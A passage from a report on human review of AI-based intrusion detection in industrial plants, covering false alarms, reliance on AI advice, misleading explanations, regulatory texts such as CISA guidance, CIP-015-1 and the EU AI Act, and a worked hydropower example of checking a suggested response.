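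The distinction matters when staff label alarms for retraining. Suppose a contractor scans a plant's controllers during an approved test and the detector flags the scan. If staff label the alarm a false positive and engineers retrain the detector to ignore such scans, it will also ignore an attacker's scan. It would be safer to leave the detector unchanged and link the alarm to the test's work order.

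Interviewees found an alarm easy to verify when they knew why the tool had raised it and what was normal at the site. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a "drop table", which is also the name of a database command, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Anyone who knew the product range could dismiss it at once. Another team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic that came from a newly installed security tool. The networking team sat next to the investigating team but did not know the cause. Analysts had less confidence in alarms from closed products that gave only a one-sentence description and no reason.

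Only two survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so the study mostly describes older products. Its account of missing context probably applies to anomaly detection too, since it is even harder to infer the cause from an unusual reading than from a matched signature.

### Sorting alarms without machine advice

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) tested how the share of false alarms affects the people who sort alarms. The 51 participants, recruited at an American university, each judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two distant cities within too short a time to travel between them. They could escalate an alarm to a senior analyst or dismiss it. Half the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

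| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks escalated (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were attacks (median) | 80% | 33% |
| All decisions correct (mean) | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm (mean) | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

The smaller share of alarms that were real attacks explains most of the drop in precision from 80% to 33%, though the paper attributes it to changes in how people judged the alarms, such as escalating more of them to be safe. If people in both groups escalated 80% of attacks and 20% of harmless alarms, the group with 25 of each would escalate 20 attacks and 5 harmless alarms, a precision of 80%. The group with 7 attacks and 43 harmless alarms would escalate 5.6 and 8.6 on average, so precision would fall to 39% with no change in judgement.

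The extra time is harder to dismiss. Even 86% is low for a plant where nearly every alarm may be false. The paper also discusses an earlier experiment in which people got worse at spotting malicious emails as those emails became rarer.

Professionals can classify an alarm correctly without being able to justify the decision. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 SOC employees real alarms from their own workplace. The employees classified 83% of the alarms correctly but rarely gave a correct justification. A log that records only "approved" or "rejected" therefore can't show whether the reviewer found the relevant evidence, relied on habit or guessed.

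### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises research showing that frequent false alarms often cause under-reliance, which means rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice. It can lead people to carry out a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the tool did not mention it.

Overall accuracy doesn't show how often reviewers accept wrong advice or reject correct advice. Suppose a tool gives the right advice in 80 cases out of 100. A reviewer who accepts everything is right 80 times. A second reviewer who catches half of the 20 errors but also rejects 8 of the 80 correct suggestions is right 82 times. Their scores are almost equal, but the second reviewer has stopped ten wrong actions and blocked eight right ones. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for correct and incorrect advice.

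In *ContextBuddy*, Ronal Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) tested an assistant that selects the data most relevant to an alert. Twelve of the 13 participants had never used an intrusion detection system. In each condition, every participant classified four alerts: one attack and one normal event that the underlying classifier had labelled correctly, one false alarm, and one attack that the classifier had missed.

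| | All data shown | Assistant selected the data | Participant could switch between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 65.4% | 86.5% | 65.4% |
| Correct on the false alarm | 0 of 13 | 7 of 13 | 0 of 13 |
| Correct on the missed attack | 11 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 8 of 13 |
| Time per alert | 187 seconds | 142 seconds | 183 seconds |

Participants gave 11 more correct answers out of 52 with the assistant's selection, and seven of those 11 were on the false alarm. This is encouraging, but each person saw only one false alarm in each condition. The option to switch always came last, so tiredness may have lowered scores in that condition. Participants also said that the two views sometimes pointed to different answers and that they didn't know which to believe.

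The assistant showed evidence for and against each type of event but did not recommend an answer, so the experiment can't show how often people would follow a wrong recommendation. Participants also rated machine-generated explanations in the condition with all the data, so that condition involved AI too.

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of pilots, shows how a bad recommendation can affect decisions. In one scenario, the AI favoured Hanover, an airport that was running out of capacity. Without AI, one of eight pilots chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With three different versions of the AI, six, four and three of eight pilots did so. The groups were so small that only the difference between one and six is hard to attribute to chance. The pilots were choosing an airport, not responding to an attack, but like plant operators they were experienced people responsible for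 a physical system.

Security tasks show a similar pattern. Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) describes a study in which people with a language model were better at spotting phishing emails but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder tasks. Telling reviewers that advice comes from a machine may not make them more careful. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (2026), participants perceived as much bias in a person's recommendation as in an AI's, and perceived more bias only when they disagreed with the recommendation.

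The best evidence for assisted review comes from a randomised trial of a Microsoft agent that sorts reported phishing emails. According to SecureWorld's *Alert Fatigue Was the Old Problem. Decision Latency Is the New One*, the trial had 167 analysts, and those with the agent improved the accuracy of their verdicts by 77%. They also spent 53% more time on malicious emails and did not tend to accept the agent's verdicts that an email was malicious without checking them. Accepting mistaken verdicts that an email is safe would be more dangerous. An email is also easier to check than a plant, because most of the evidence is in the message itself.

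### Whether explanations help

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four ways of explaining an AI's recommendation. Rajhans works for the security company Palo Alto Networks. Twelve analysts and twelve graduate students each classified 16 alerts, four with each kind of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert |
|---|---|---|
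| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| Confidence bar with optional reasoning | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

The written reasoning was the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted it uncritically, so it's odd that Rajhans recommends it as the main explanation for junior analysts. Statements about what would have changed the recommendation took longer to use and felt more demanding, probably because they gave people something to test. For example, one statement was that the alert would have had a lower priority if its source address had not been on a list of known threats. An analyst can check whether that listing is out of date.

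The experiment had no condition without advice, and Rajhans does not report results separately for right and wrong recommendations. So the 82% could come from people catching the AI's errors or agreeing more often with an AI that was usually right.

*Trusting the Tool* notes that earlier experiments found explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem unaided. Asking people to decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance. For a tank alarm, the screen could first show the level, inflow and pump state, then record the operator's judgment, and then display the tool's suggestion. This takes extra time, so it makes most sense for actions that are hard to reverse.

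An operator can also measure how its own staff respond to AI output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes exercises in which the AI's output contains deliberate mistakes and supervisors see who reports them. A plant could run such drills in a simulated control room like the one in *Managing the unexpected* (2025), where 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, operated a simulated formaldehyde plant with different levels of support. The drill should mix correct and incorrect suggestions so that staff can't pass by rejecting everything.

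### When the explanation names the wrong sensor

Industrial detectors often explain an alarm by listing the sensors or actuators that contributed most to it. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) tested whether the component the attacker had manipulated topped the list. The tests used 156 manipulations from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and a simulated chemical plant. The simplest method ranks components by the difference between their actual and predicted values at the moment of the alarm.

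| Detector | Manipulated component ranked first | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Linear forecast | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (a statistical method) | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 39% | 68% |
| GRU (a recurrent network) | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM (another recurrent network) | 24% | 66% |

These percentages cover only attacks that the detector found. Even with the best detector in each column, the top entry was wrong in 61% of cases, and the manipulated component was missing from the top ten in 28%.

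Timing is one reason. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor made the plant shut down part of its filtration. The sensor's error was too small to set off the alarm, which came more than 100 seconds later, after other parts of the plant had reacted. By then many readings looked abnormal, and the list could easily show a consequence instead of the cause. Very early alarms are also a problem, because the neural detectors examine the last 50 readings, and nearly all of these are still normal just after an attack starts.

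More elaborate explanation methods did better when the 50 readings began exactly with the attack. With that timing and the GRU detector, the LEMNA method placed the manipulated component in the top 8% of the list on average, compared with the top 24% at the moment of the alarm. But staff don't know when an attack began. Fung and colleagues got their best practical results by combining three methods and calculating the list 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. A tool that shows a list immediately should therefore update it, and a reviewer should be wary of acting on the first version.

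Suppose an attacker falsifies a tank's level sensor, the controller speeds up a pump in response, and the tool names the pump as the cause. A reviewer who opens the tool's chart will see the pump running unusually fast, which seems to confirm the explanation. The reviewer may then approve isolating the pump while the false level reading remains. Checking more of the tool's output won't necessarily help, because it all comes from the same readings. A separate gauge or a call to someone at the tank could reveal the mistake.

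Operators may still find an imperfect list useful as a starting point. In a survey, seven people with experience of industrial systems rated the usefulness of a list of 20 components that omitted the right one 10% of the time at 3.1 out of 5. They rated a list of two components that omitted the right one 40% of the time at 2.0. However, longer lists take more time to check.

### How many checks fit into a shift

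The number of people needed for review is

alarms per shift × minutes per check / minutes each person has for checks.

Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, estimates that large organisations receive more than 3,000 alerts a day, or about 1,000 per eight-hour shift. The table is based on each analyst having six hours of the shift for checks. The times in the first three rows come from the experiments above, and the last is assumed for a check that involves calling a colleague.

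| Time per check | Work per shift | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 21.4 seconds | 5.9 hours | 1 |
| 142 seconds | 39.4 hours | 7 |
| 187 seconds | 51.9 hours | 9 |
| 10 minutes | 166.7 hours | 28 |

A team of three would have 65 seconds per alert, less than half the time the *ContextBuddy* participants took even with help. The team would have to hurry or leave alerts unopened. Fuchs cites a survey in which two thirds of SOC teams could not keep up, and writes that many organisations leave nearly half of all alerts uninvestigated.

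A plant with a strict limit on false alarms is in a much better position. If the limit is three a day, or one per shift, staff can spend half an hour on each and send someone to read a gauge. But when Koistinen and colleagues ran their 2015 detector on later data, it raised three or four false alarms an hour. That would be about 29 a shift, and checking each for half an hour would take more than 14 hours. Drift can therefore leave staff with more alarms than they can check, as well as making the detector less accurate.

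Removing a few bad detection rules may save more time than hiring analysts. At the SOC in *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a minority of the rules caused much of the unnecessary work, while some rules that rarely raised alerts helped find real incidents. Software can also shorten each check. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes an AI assistant in a working SOC that gathers evidence from several systems and drafts the report, but leaves the decision to the analyst.

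Another option is to let AI dismiss alarms before people see them. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an AI agent dismissed 73.4% of false alarms and recognised 97.1% of real incidents. If 990 of the 1,000 alerts in the example were false, people would have about 273 left to check. At 142 seconds each, that would take two analysts instead of seven. But the agent also dismissed 14 of the 475 real incidents in the test. If a site used the agent this way, no one would see such incidents unless staff checked a sample of the dismissed alarms.

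### When waiting costs more than a mistake

Review can also come too late. Alahmadi and colleagues describe the 2013 theft of customers' card data from the American retailer Target. A new detection tool found the malware and alerted one security team, which passed the alarm to another team that took no action. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had turned that function off.

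Security staff disagree about whether to turn such automated functions on. In the interviews for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), one practitioner considered automated actions too risky. Another said that delay was riskier, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees had already automated part of the work on impossible-travel alerts, the kind that participants judged in the 2023 experiment.

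How much a delay matters depends on the attack. The intruders at Littleton stayed for months, and those at the smaller Polish heating plant left signs for at least eight days before the turbine stopped. A three-minute review would have made no difference in either case. At the larger Polish plant, a data-wiping program was already running on more than 100 computers. If the security software had waited 142 seconds for one person to approve a single response for all of them, the program would have kept overwriting files during that time. Reviewing the computers one at a time would have taken almost four hours. The hydropower plant's regulation signal changes every two seconds, so 71 more signals would arrive during a 142-second review.

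Speed alone doesn't justify automation, because a wrong action also takes effect immediately. SecureWorld proposes asking how hard a response would be to undo if it were wrong. By that test, there is a strong case for automatically saving extra logs, stopping one program on an office computer or locking an ordinary office account. The case is weak for automatically isolating a pump controller or telling a controller to ignore a sensor, because the physical effects may be permanent. Plants already have safety instrumented systems for hazards that develop too fast for people to handle.

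The harm an action can do also depends on its target. Locking an engineer's email account overnight is a nuisance, but locking the account the night shift uses to control the pumps could leave nobody able to shut them off.

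## What official guidance and law ask of operators

People who review a tool's suggestions catch only some of its errors, so the checks an operator has to make matter. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology (OT). Binding rules on network monitoring will start to apply to the more important parts of the North American power grid in October 2028. The European Union's AI Act will regulate some of the AI used in essential services from December 2027. None of these texts sets a minimum detection rate or a maximum false-alarm rate.

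### The December 2025 guidance

The guidance comes from CISA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and CISA's counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. Attack detection is only one of its subjects, as it covers machine learning, large language models and AI agents (software that can take actions by itself) throughout a plant. The agencies say that before adopting AI, operators should consider whether an established technology already meets the need. For attack detection, this could be a fixed list of permitted connections, which would have been enough to catch the scan at the smaller Polish heating plant.

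To deal with drift, CISA advises operators to monitor the model, refine it with new plant data and test it in simulation before deployment. It also advises them to decide in advance how poor the model's performance can get before they return to conventional automation. However, Shi and colleagues found that updating can make a detector less accurate, so testing before deployment is essential. For a detector, the tests would have to include attacks as well as normal operation.

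The agencies treat false alarms as a possible safety problem. False alarms can cause unnecessary downtime and distract operators, who may then make mistakes. In a fictional example, a company considers using AI to predict generator failures. It sets numerical limits or targets for network use (at most 80% of bandwidth), downtime (25% less) and maintenance costs (15% less), but requires only that false alarms be "rare". Because that requirement has no number, a supplier could claim to meet it with three false alarms a day.

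CISA advises operators to know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and how the false positives compare with the base rate of true positives. If a site accepts three false alarms a day and its detector catches one attack a year, staff will see 1,095 false alarms for every real one. Few sites know how many attacks to expect, but even catching ten a year would mean about 110 false alarms for every real one.

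Staff who rely on AI may also forget how to run equipment by hand, misread the tool's output, or overlook a danger because the tool missed it. CISA recommends clear procedures and training in how to check an output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or a person's own senses. Such checks would work well for the town's water tank, but they would help less against an intruder who has stolen a login and not yet interfered with the physical process.

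When a model gives no reasons, it is hard for staff to find its errors and for auditors to trace its decisions. CISA suggests that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its decisions and, where possible, use models that people can interpret. CISA also considers it an open question whether current explanation methods are adequate for OT. Tests by Fung and colleagues justify that caution, since detectors often identified the wrong component as the cause.

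The guidance is firmest about language models, which can invent plausible but false information. CISA writes that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. This refers to physical safety, so it would cover deciding whether to keep a pump running during an attack. It does not rule out using a language model to summarise alarms or draft a recommendation for a person to decide on. But if that person approves the draft after a few seconds, this differs little in practice from letting the model decide. CISA gives no test results to support the statement.

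### Tools that recommend and tools that act

CISA advises operators to put a passive tool's recommendations through the plant's usual process for approving changes. This suits a recommendation to tighten a firewall rule next week, but is less suitable during an attack, because a process designed for planned work may take days. To act on urgent recommendations, a plant would need a faster version, with someone on every shift authorized to approve or refuse them.

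CISA is more cautious about active tools, which directly affect control. Where AI changes the logic that a controller runs, CISA recommends safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or changes of state that give a person a chance to intervene. At the water tank, engineers could let the tool vary the pump's speed only within a fixed range. The tool could check the water level against a second sensor before each change, and wait for a person's approval before stopping the pump.

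The hydropower software followed only part of this advice in its published test. Its two corrections were set in advance, which limited what it could do, but nobody had to approve the switch to local mode.

Isolating a computer is harder to classify, because a tool that does this sends no command to the pump but may prevent staff from sending one. Operators would be wise to treat such a tool as active.

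CISA prefers designs that send data out of the OT network without giving the AI system lasting access to it, and recommends one-way transfer where data must reach the business network. If the link is truly one-way, a tool on the receiving side cannot send a command to a controller, even if it malfunctions. Operators should also ask suppliers to let them switch off AI features and to report any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

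Operators do not have to follow this guidance, since CISA states that the document imposes no requirements. Contributors included Darktrace, Nozomi Networks, Cisco, Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which all sell security monitoring products, as well as the oil company BP and Australian infrastructure organisations. The acknowledgements do not explain what each contributed. The document does little to promote suppliers' products, since it advises operators to consider established technology first, but it sets no minimum accuracy for those products to meet.

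### What CIP-015-1 requires of power companies

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. NERC's *CIP-015-1* requires power companies to monitor traffic inside the protected networks of their more important control systems. They must have documented processes for

- collecting network data, with a risk-based reason for the choice of data
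- detecting anomalous activity in those data
- evaluating that activity to decide what to do next.

The standard does not define "anomalous" or set a deadline for the evaluation. Texas RE, a regional body that oversees compliance, lists the company's own definition of the word among the points to consider. As evidence of evaluation, a company can show its methods, the actions it took or its procedure for escalating an alarm. Spangenberg, in *Reliability Standard CIP-015-1 and the Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM) Journey*, adds that the evaluation may include reviewing response plans with operational staff. That review would be a good time to check whether a proposed response is safe for the plant, but the standard does not require the check.

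The standard doesn't mention AI, so a company can use a trained detector, a fixed list of permitted connections or both. Omitting any one of the three processes is a high-severity violation, and omitting all three is a severe one. The severity doesn't depend on how well the detector works. A company whose detector missed nine out of ten attacks could still comply if it documented its methods and evaluated whatever the detector flagged.

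Companies must keep data on activity they judge anomalous at least until they have dealt with it, and must protect that data from unauthorised deletion or changes. They don't have to retain monitoring data unrelated to a detected anomaly. This is a serious weakness when a detector misses an attack, because a company that kept only the minimum might have deleted the kind of network records that investigators relied on at the smaller Polish plant.

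The standard covers control systems that NERC's rules class as high-impact, and medium-impact ones that outside networks can reach. It exempts communication links between separately protected networks. It does not apply to waterworks, gas suppliers, or a small utility like Littleton's, which is not part of the bulk electric system.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approved the standard in June 2025. Brooks's *NERC CIP-015-1 Is Approved* gives the effective date as 1 October 2028, which applies to control centres. Medium-impact systems elsewhere have until 1 October 2030. FERC also gave NERC until 1 September 2026 to write changes extending the monitoring to systems that control or monitor electronic and physical access but sit outside the protected networks. The proposed text in NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard CIP-015-2* (2025)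 widens the scope in this way but keeps the duty to evaluate anomalies.

### Which tools the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act (European Union, 2024) regulates AI according to the harm it could do. The strictest duties for permitted uses apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, and in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

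In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its supplier intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. It also qualifies if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property, whatever the supplier intended.

Tools used solely for cybersecurity may fall outside this category, because Recital 55 of the Act states that such components should not count as safety components. A recital helps courts interpret a law but is not itself binding. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, applies the exclusion to software that monitors network traffic on an electricity grid, alerts security staff, and works independently of the systems that control the grid. Most network detectors that only raise alarms would probably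 fit this description.

The exclusion is harder to apply to a tool that also acts on the plant. Suppose a supplier sells software purely as protection against hackers, and it responds to an alarm by setting the tank's controller to ignore the level sensor. A mistake could flood a building or leave the town without water. Because a malfunction could endanger people, an operator should not assume that the exclusion applies, even though the software has a cybersecurity purpose.

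Detectors that use plant measurements are also difficult to classify. In the Commission's examples, a tool that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about load distribution or shutdowns, but not if it detects them for a human operator to check, because it then only "exists to enrich the decision-making process". A detector that sends alarms to a control room could match either description. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that, as a general principle in the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class.

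The Commission excludes a tool that warns a grid control centre about possible outages, partly on the grounds that a false warning would not create an outage. This argument is weak because it holds only if the operator does nothing harmful in response, and in the Commission's own example the operator can respond by switching loads.

According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft guidelines also treat a system as high-risk in this category only if its user is an organisation that authorities have designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same detector could therefore be high-risk at a large waterworks but not at a small one. The European Commission (2026) notes that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

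### Human oversight and the postponement

If a tool is high-risk, Article 14 of the AI Act requires its supplier to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those overseeing it must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such tools. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output and stop the tool safely. Article 26 requires the organisation using the tool to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

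Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each action in advance. (It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.) A tool could therefore isolate a device on its own if trained staff can supervise and stop it. Their ability to stop it may be of little use if the action takes effect in a second and its physical results are permanent.

Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the supplier must state the accuracy levels and measures in the instructions for use. Buyers would then have a figure to check, but overall accuracy means little where attacks are rare, so operators would still need to ask for the detection rate and the false-alarm rate.

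The July 2026 regulation left these articles unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU delayed them because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when the standards appear.

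Many tools will be exempt from the duties for longer. A system already in service on 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, and its supplier may keep selling new units of the unchanged model. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include some municipal waterworks, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Operators may need to retrain a detector on new plant data because of drift, but the provision on existing systems does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether they would lose the exemption by doing so.

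### NIST's unfinished profile

NIST is writing voluntary guidance on AI and cybersecurity for organisations in general, not specifically for OT. The preliminary draft, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and withstanding attacks that use AI. It is organised around NIST's existing Cybersecurity Framework, including the parts on detecting and responding to attacks.

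The draft is still far from final. Public comments closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST held three online working sessions in April and May. In mid-November, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page still listed the project's status as "Reviewing Comments". (The page now uses "super intelligence" where the draft has "artificial intelligence".) NIST had planned to release a fuller public draft in 2026, which would also need revision. Participants at a January workshop discussed the need for more specific guidance and worked examples (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). Operators can use the draft for ideas, but they shouldn't write its details into a contract yet.

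### Accuracy, approval and records compared

The table leaves out NIST's profile because its content may still change.

| | December 2025 guidance | CIP-015-1 | EU AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it binding? | No | Yes, from October 2028 | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Does it set an accuracy threshold? | No; operators should set their own | No | No number; accuracy must be "appropriate", and the supplier must declare it |
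| Who must approve an action? | No named role; operators and engineers should take part in critical decisions | No named role; the company decides how to evaluate anomalies | Nobody in advance; trained people must be able to override or stop the system |
| What must the operator record? | Advises logging inputs, outputs and times, and identifying the AI separately from people and other machines | Data on anomalies until the company has dealt with them; evidence of compliance for three years | The system's automatic event logs, for at least six months |

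Operators who want a limit on false alarms or missed attacks therefore have to set it themselves, preferably in the purchase contract. They also have to decide who may approve each kind of action, because a company could still comply with CIP-015-1 if a security analyst evaluated an alarm and isolated a controller without asking the control room.

None of the three texts expressly requires a record of why a reviewer accepted or rejected a particular suggestion. Giving the AI its own identity in the logs, as CISA advises, would at least show whether the software or a person issued a command. Operators would need a separate note of the evidence the reviewer relied on, because without it investigators could not tell whether anyone had checked the tank before clicking "approve".

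The minimum storage times are also short compared with how long known intrusions have lasted. The attackers at Littleton had been inside for about nine months when the FBI called, and at the large Polish plant at least seven months passed between the first known intrusion and the attempt to wipe its computers. In both cases, an operator who deleted logs after six months would have lost the records of how the intruders got in.

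## Checking one suggested action, step by step

The official texts leave operators to work out most of the procedure for accepting or refusing a suggested action. An invented case shows how a site might do this. All the plant's figures, including the probabilities and costs, are illustrative.

A hydropower plant has two turbines, each scheduled to produce 10 megawatts. The grid company sends a regulation signal to raise or lower the plant's total output by up to 5 megawatts. Since 14:06 the requested increase has kept growing, and output has climbed from 20 to 24 megawatts. At 14:10 a monitoring tool reports that someone has falsified the signal. The tool suggests switching to local mode, in which the turbines stop following the signal and return to their schedule.

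The hydropower software that Singh and colleagues tested made this switch by itself. Here a security analyst checks the suggestion, and the shift engineer, who runs the plant, decides. In the meantime the control room holds both turbines at their current output for five minutes, a step the plant approved in advance. The plant's procedure has ten steps:

1. Compare the signal with a source that the attacker would not also control.
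2. Look for maintenance or a known fault that explains the alarm.
3. Ask whether the action fits the diagnosis.
4. Work out what it will do to the physical process and whether staff can undo it.
5. Try it on a test system or model if there is time.
6. Get approval from someone who knows the process.
7. Apply it to the smallest part first.
8. Watch a measure chosen beforehand.
9. Reverse the action if that measure worsens.
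10. Record the result.

### A source the attacker does not control

The plant's own record of the signal is useless for this check, because if an attacker inside the grid company's network sent a false number, the plant would have stored the same one.

The analyst instead asks the control room to read a frequency meter wired directly to the plant's connection to the grid. Frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz when a grid has too much power and falls below it when there is too little. The meter has shown about 60.03 hertz for four minutes, while the signal to supply more power has continued. This is suspicious but not conclusive, because the grid company also balances flows with its neighbours, so the signal and the frequency can briefly conflict.

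The analyst also phones the grid company, using a number from a printed list. The dispatcher expects the plant to be reducing its output. The call is weaker evidence than the meter because the dispatcher's screen may depend on the network the attacker has entered.

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) supports this step, recommending that organisations first review a new report to verify that an incident has occurred, and that they combine information from several sources. For the most critical processes, NIST's OT guide suggests a separate network for monitoring field devices, or a digital twin, because many sensors and actuators cannot authenticate their data. The guide also warns that an inaccurate clock puts the wrong time on every record. If a signal changes every few seconds, a clock that runs half a minute slow could make genuine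 data seem to contradict the meter.

### What the second source adds

Suppose the tool performs like the one-minute detector whose 583 alarms a year included 57 real ones, a precision of about 10%. Suppose also that the second source contradicts the signal in 90% of attacks and in 5% of other alarms.

| | Attacks | Other alarms | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All alarms | 57 | 526 | about 10% |
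| Second source contradicts the signal | 51 | 26 | about 66% |
| Second source agrees with the signal | 6 | 500 | about 1% |

Doctors make the same calculation when a test result comes back. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, write it as

odds after the test = likelihood ratio × odds before the test.

The likelihood ratio is 90% divided by 5%, or 18. The odds of an attack were 57 to 526, or 0.108. Multiplying them by 18 gives new odds of 1.95, which is a probability of 1.95/2.95, or 66%.

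The tool's own chart of the signal would not have helped, because it uses the same data that set off the alarm. The chart's likelihood ratio would have been close to 1, so the probability would have stayed at about 10%.

The result also depends on how common attacks are. If they were ten times rarer than assumed, the same contradictory meter reading would raise the probability to only about 16%. The analyst would then need evidence from another independent source.

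### Maintenance and known faults

The analyst next searches the plant's maintenance log and asks the dispatcher about planned work. A technician may be testing the link, or the grid company may have changed how it calculates the signal. NIST's OT guide says that behaviour which looks like an intrusion may be normal in a plant, and it recommends tracking maintenance so that staff have records to check when they investigate. NIST's incident-response guidance adds that staff should consider known false positives before declaring an incident.

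A work order makes an attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. Suppose planned work coincides with 40% of false alarms and 5% of attacks. Finding planned work would then cut the probability of an attack from 66% to about 20%, and finding none would raise it to about 76%. This assumes planned work has no effect on the second source. A test signal from the grid company could cause both the alarm and the disagreement with the meter, so finding one would lower the probability of an attack to well below 20%.

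The work also has to explain this particular alarm. Staff at the smaller Polish heating plant wrongly blamed contractors who were on site. The analyst should therefore ask the technician what they changed and when, and whether the signal recovers when the work stops. In the invented case, neither the log nor the dispatcher has any record of work.

### How likely an attack has to be

Let p be the probability of an attack. Let B be the benefit of acting if there is an attack, and C the cost of acting if there isn't, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it beats doing nothing if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

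p > C / (B + C).

If B is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%. If B is three times C, it is 25%. Nixon and colleagues trace this rule to work by the physicians Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years ago on when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain.

Putting figures on B and C is the difficult part. A needless switch to local mode costs the plant some income, which is easy to estimate, but it also takes regulation away from the grid, which is not. Nixon and colleagues suggest turning the calculation round. They start from the probability and work out how large B would have to be compared with C:

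B / C = (1 − p) / p.

One of their examples is a healthy woman with bacteria in her urine but no symptoms, who has a 6% chance of developing them. Antibiotics would be justified only if failing to treat her when she needed it were about 16 times as bad as treating her needlessly. They judge that it isn't, so they advise waiting.

For the plant, the alarm by itself would justify local mode only if B were at least nine times C. Once the meter contradicts the signal, B needs to be only about half of C. Staff can usually judge whether B is above or below such a threshold without putting a price on everything. Nixon and colleagues recommend comparing one type of loss at a time, starting with the most important, which at a plant would mean considering service to customers and the grid before money.

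NIST rules out security measures that impair safety, so an action that might injure someone is unacceptable, however favourable the ratio.

### Whether local mode fits, and what it does to the river

Local mode is a sensible response to a false signal. It would achieve little if the attacker could also send commands directly to the turbines' controllers, so the analyst checks the controllers' logs for commands from unfamiliar addresses. It would be the wrong response if the tool had mistaken a tripped breaker for a false signal. Local mode would still be right if a broken link had corrupted the signal, but nobody would need to hunt for an intruder.

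The threshold is higher if the action might not work against the attack. If local mode works in only half of the attacks that cause such alarms, and B is 3C when it works, the average benefit is 1.5C and the threshold rises from 25% to 40%.

The engineer then considers the physical effects. Returning from 24 to 20 megawatts sends roughly a sixth less water through the turbines, so the river below the dam falls. A sudden fall can strand fish, and the plant's licence limits the drop to 10 centimetres in ten minutes. The grid also loses 4 megawatts, which helps if the signal is false, because the grid then has too much power. If the signal is genuine, the grid loses power its operator requested.

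Staff can switch local mode off in seconds, but they can't make up the missing power or save the stranded fish. The harm from a mistake also varies from day to day. If scarce grid reserves tripled C, a benefit of 1.5C would be only half the new C. The threshold would rise to 67%, and the meter's evidence alone would no longer be quite enough.

NIST's OT guide recommends this kind of focused risk assessment after staff discover an incident and before they choose a response. It gives the example of physically isolating the system under attack, which may harm operations or safety. The guide doesn't discuss local mode, but it lists moving to manual operation as a possible response and says staff should understand and communicate any effects on operations. For this plant, that means telling the grid company before switching to local mode.

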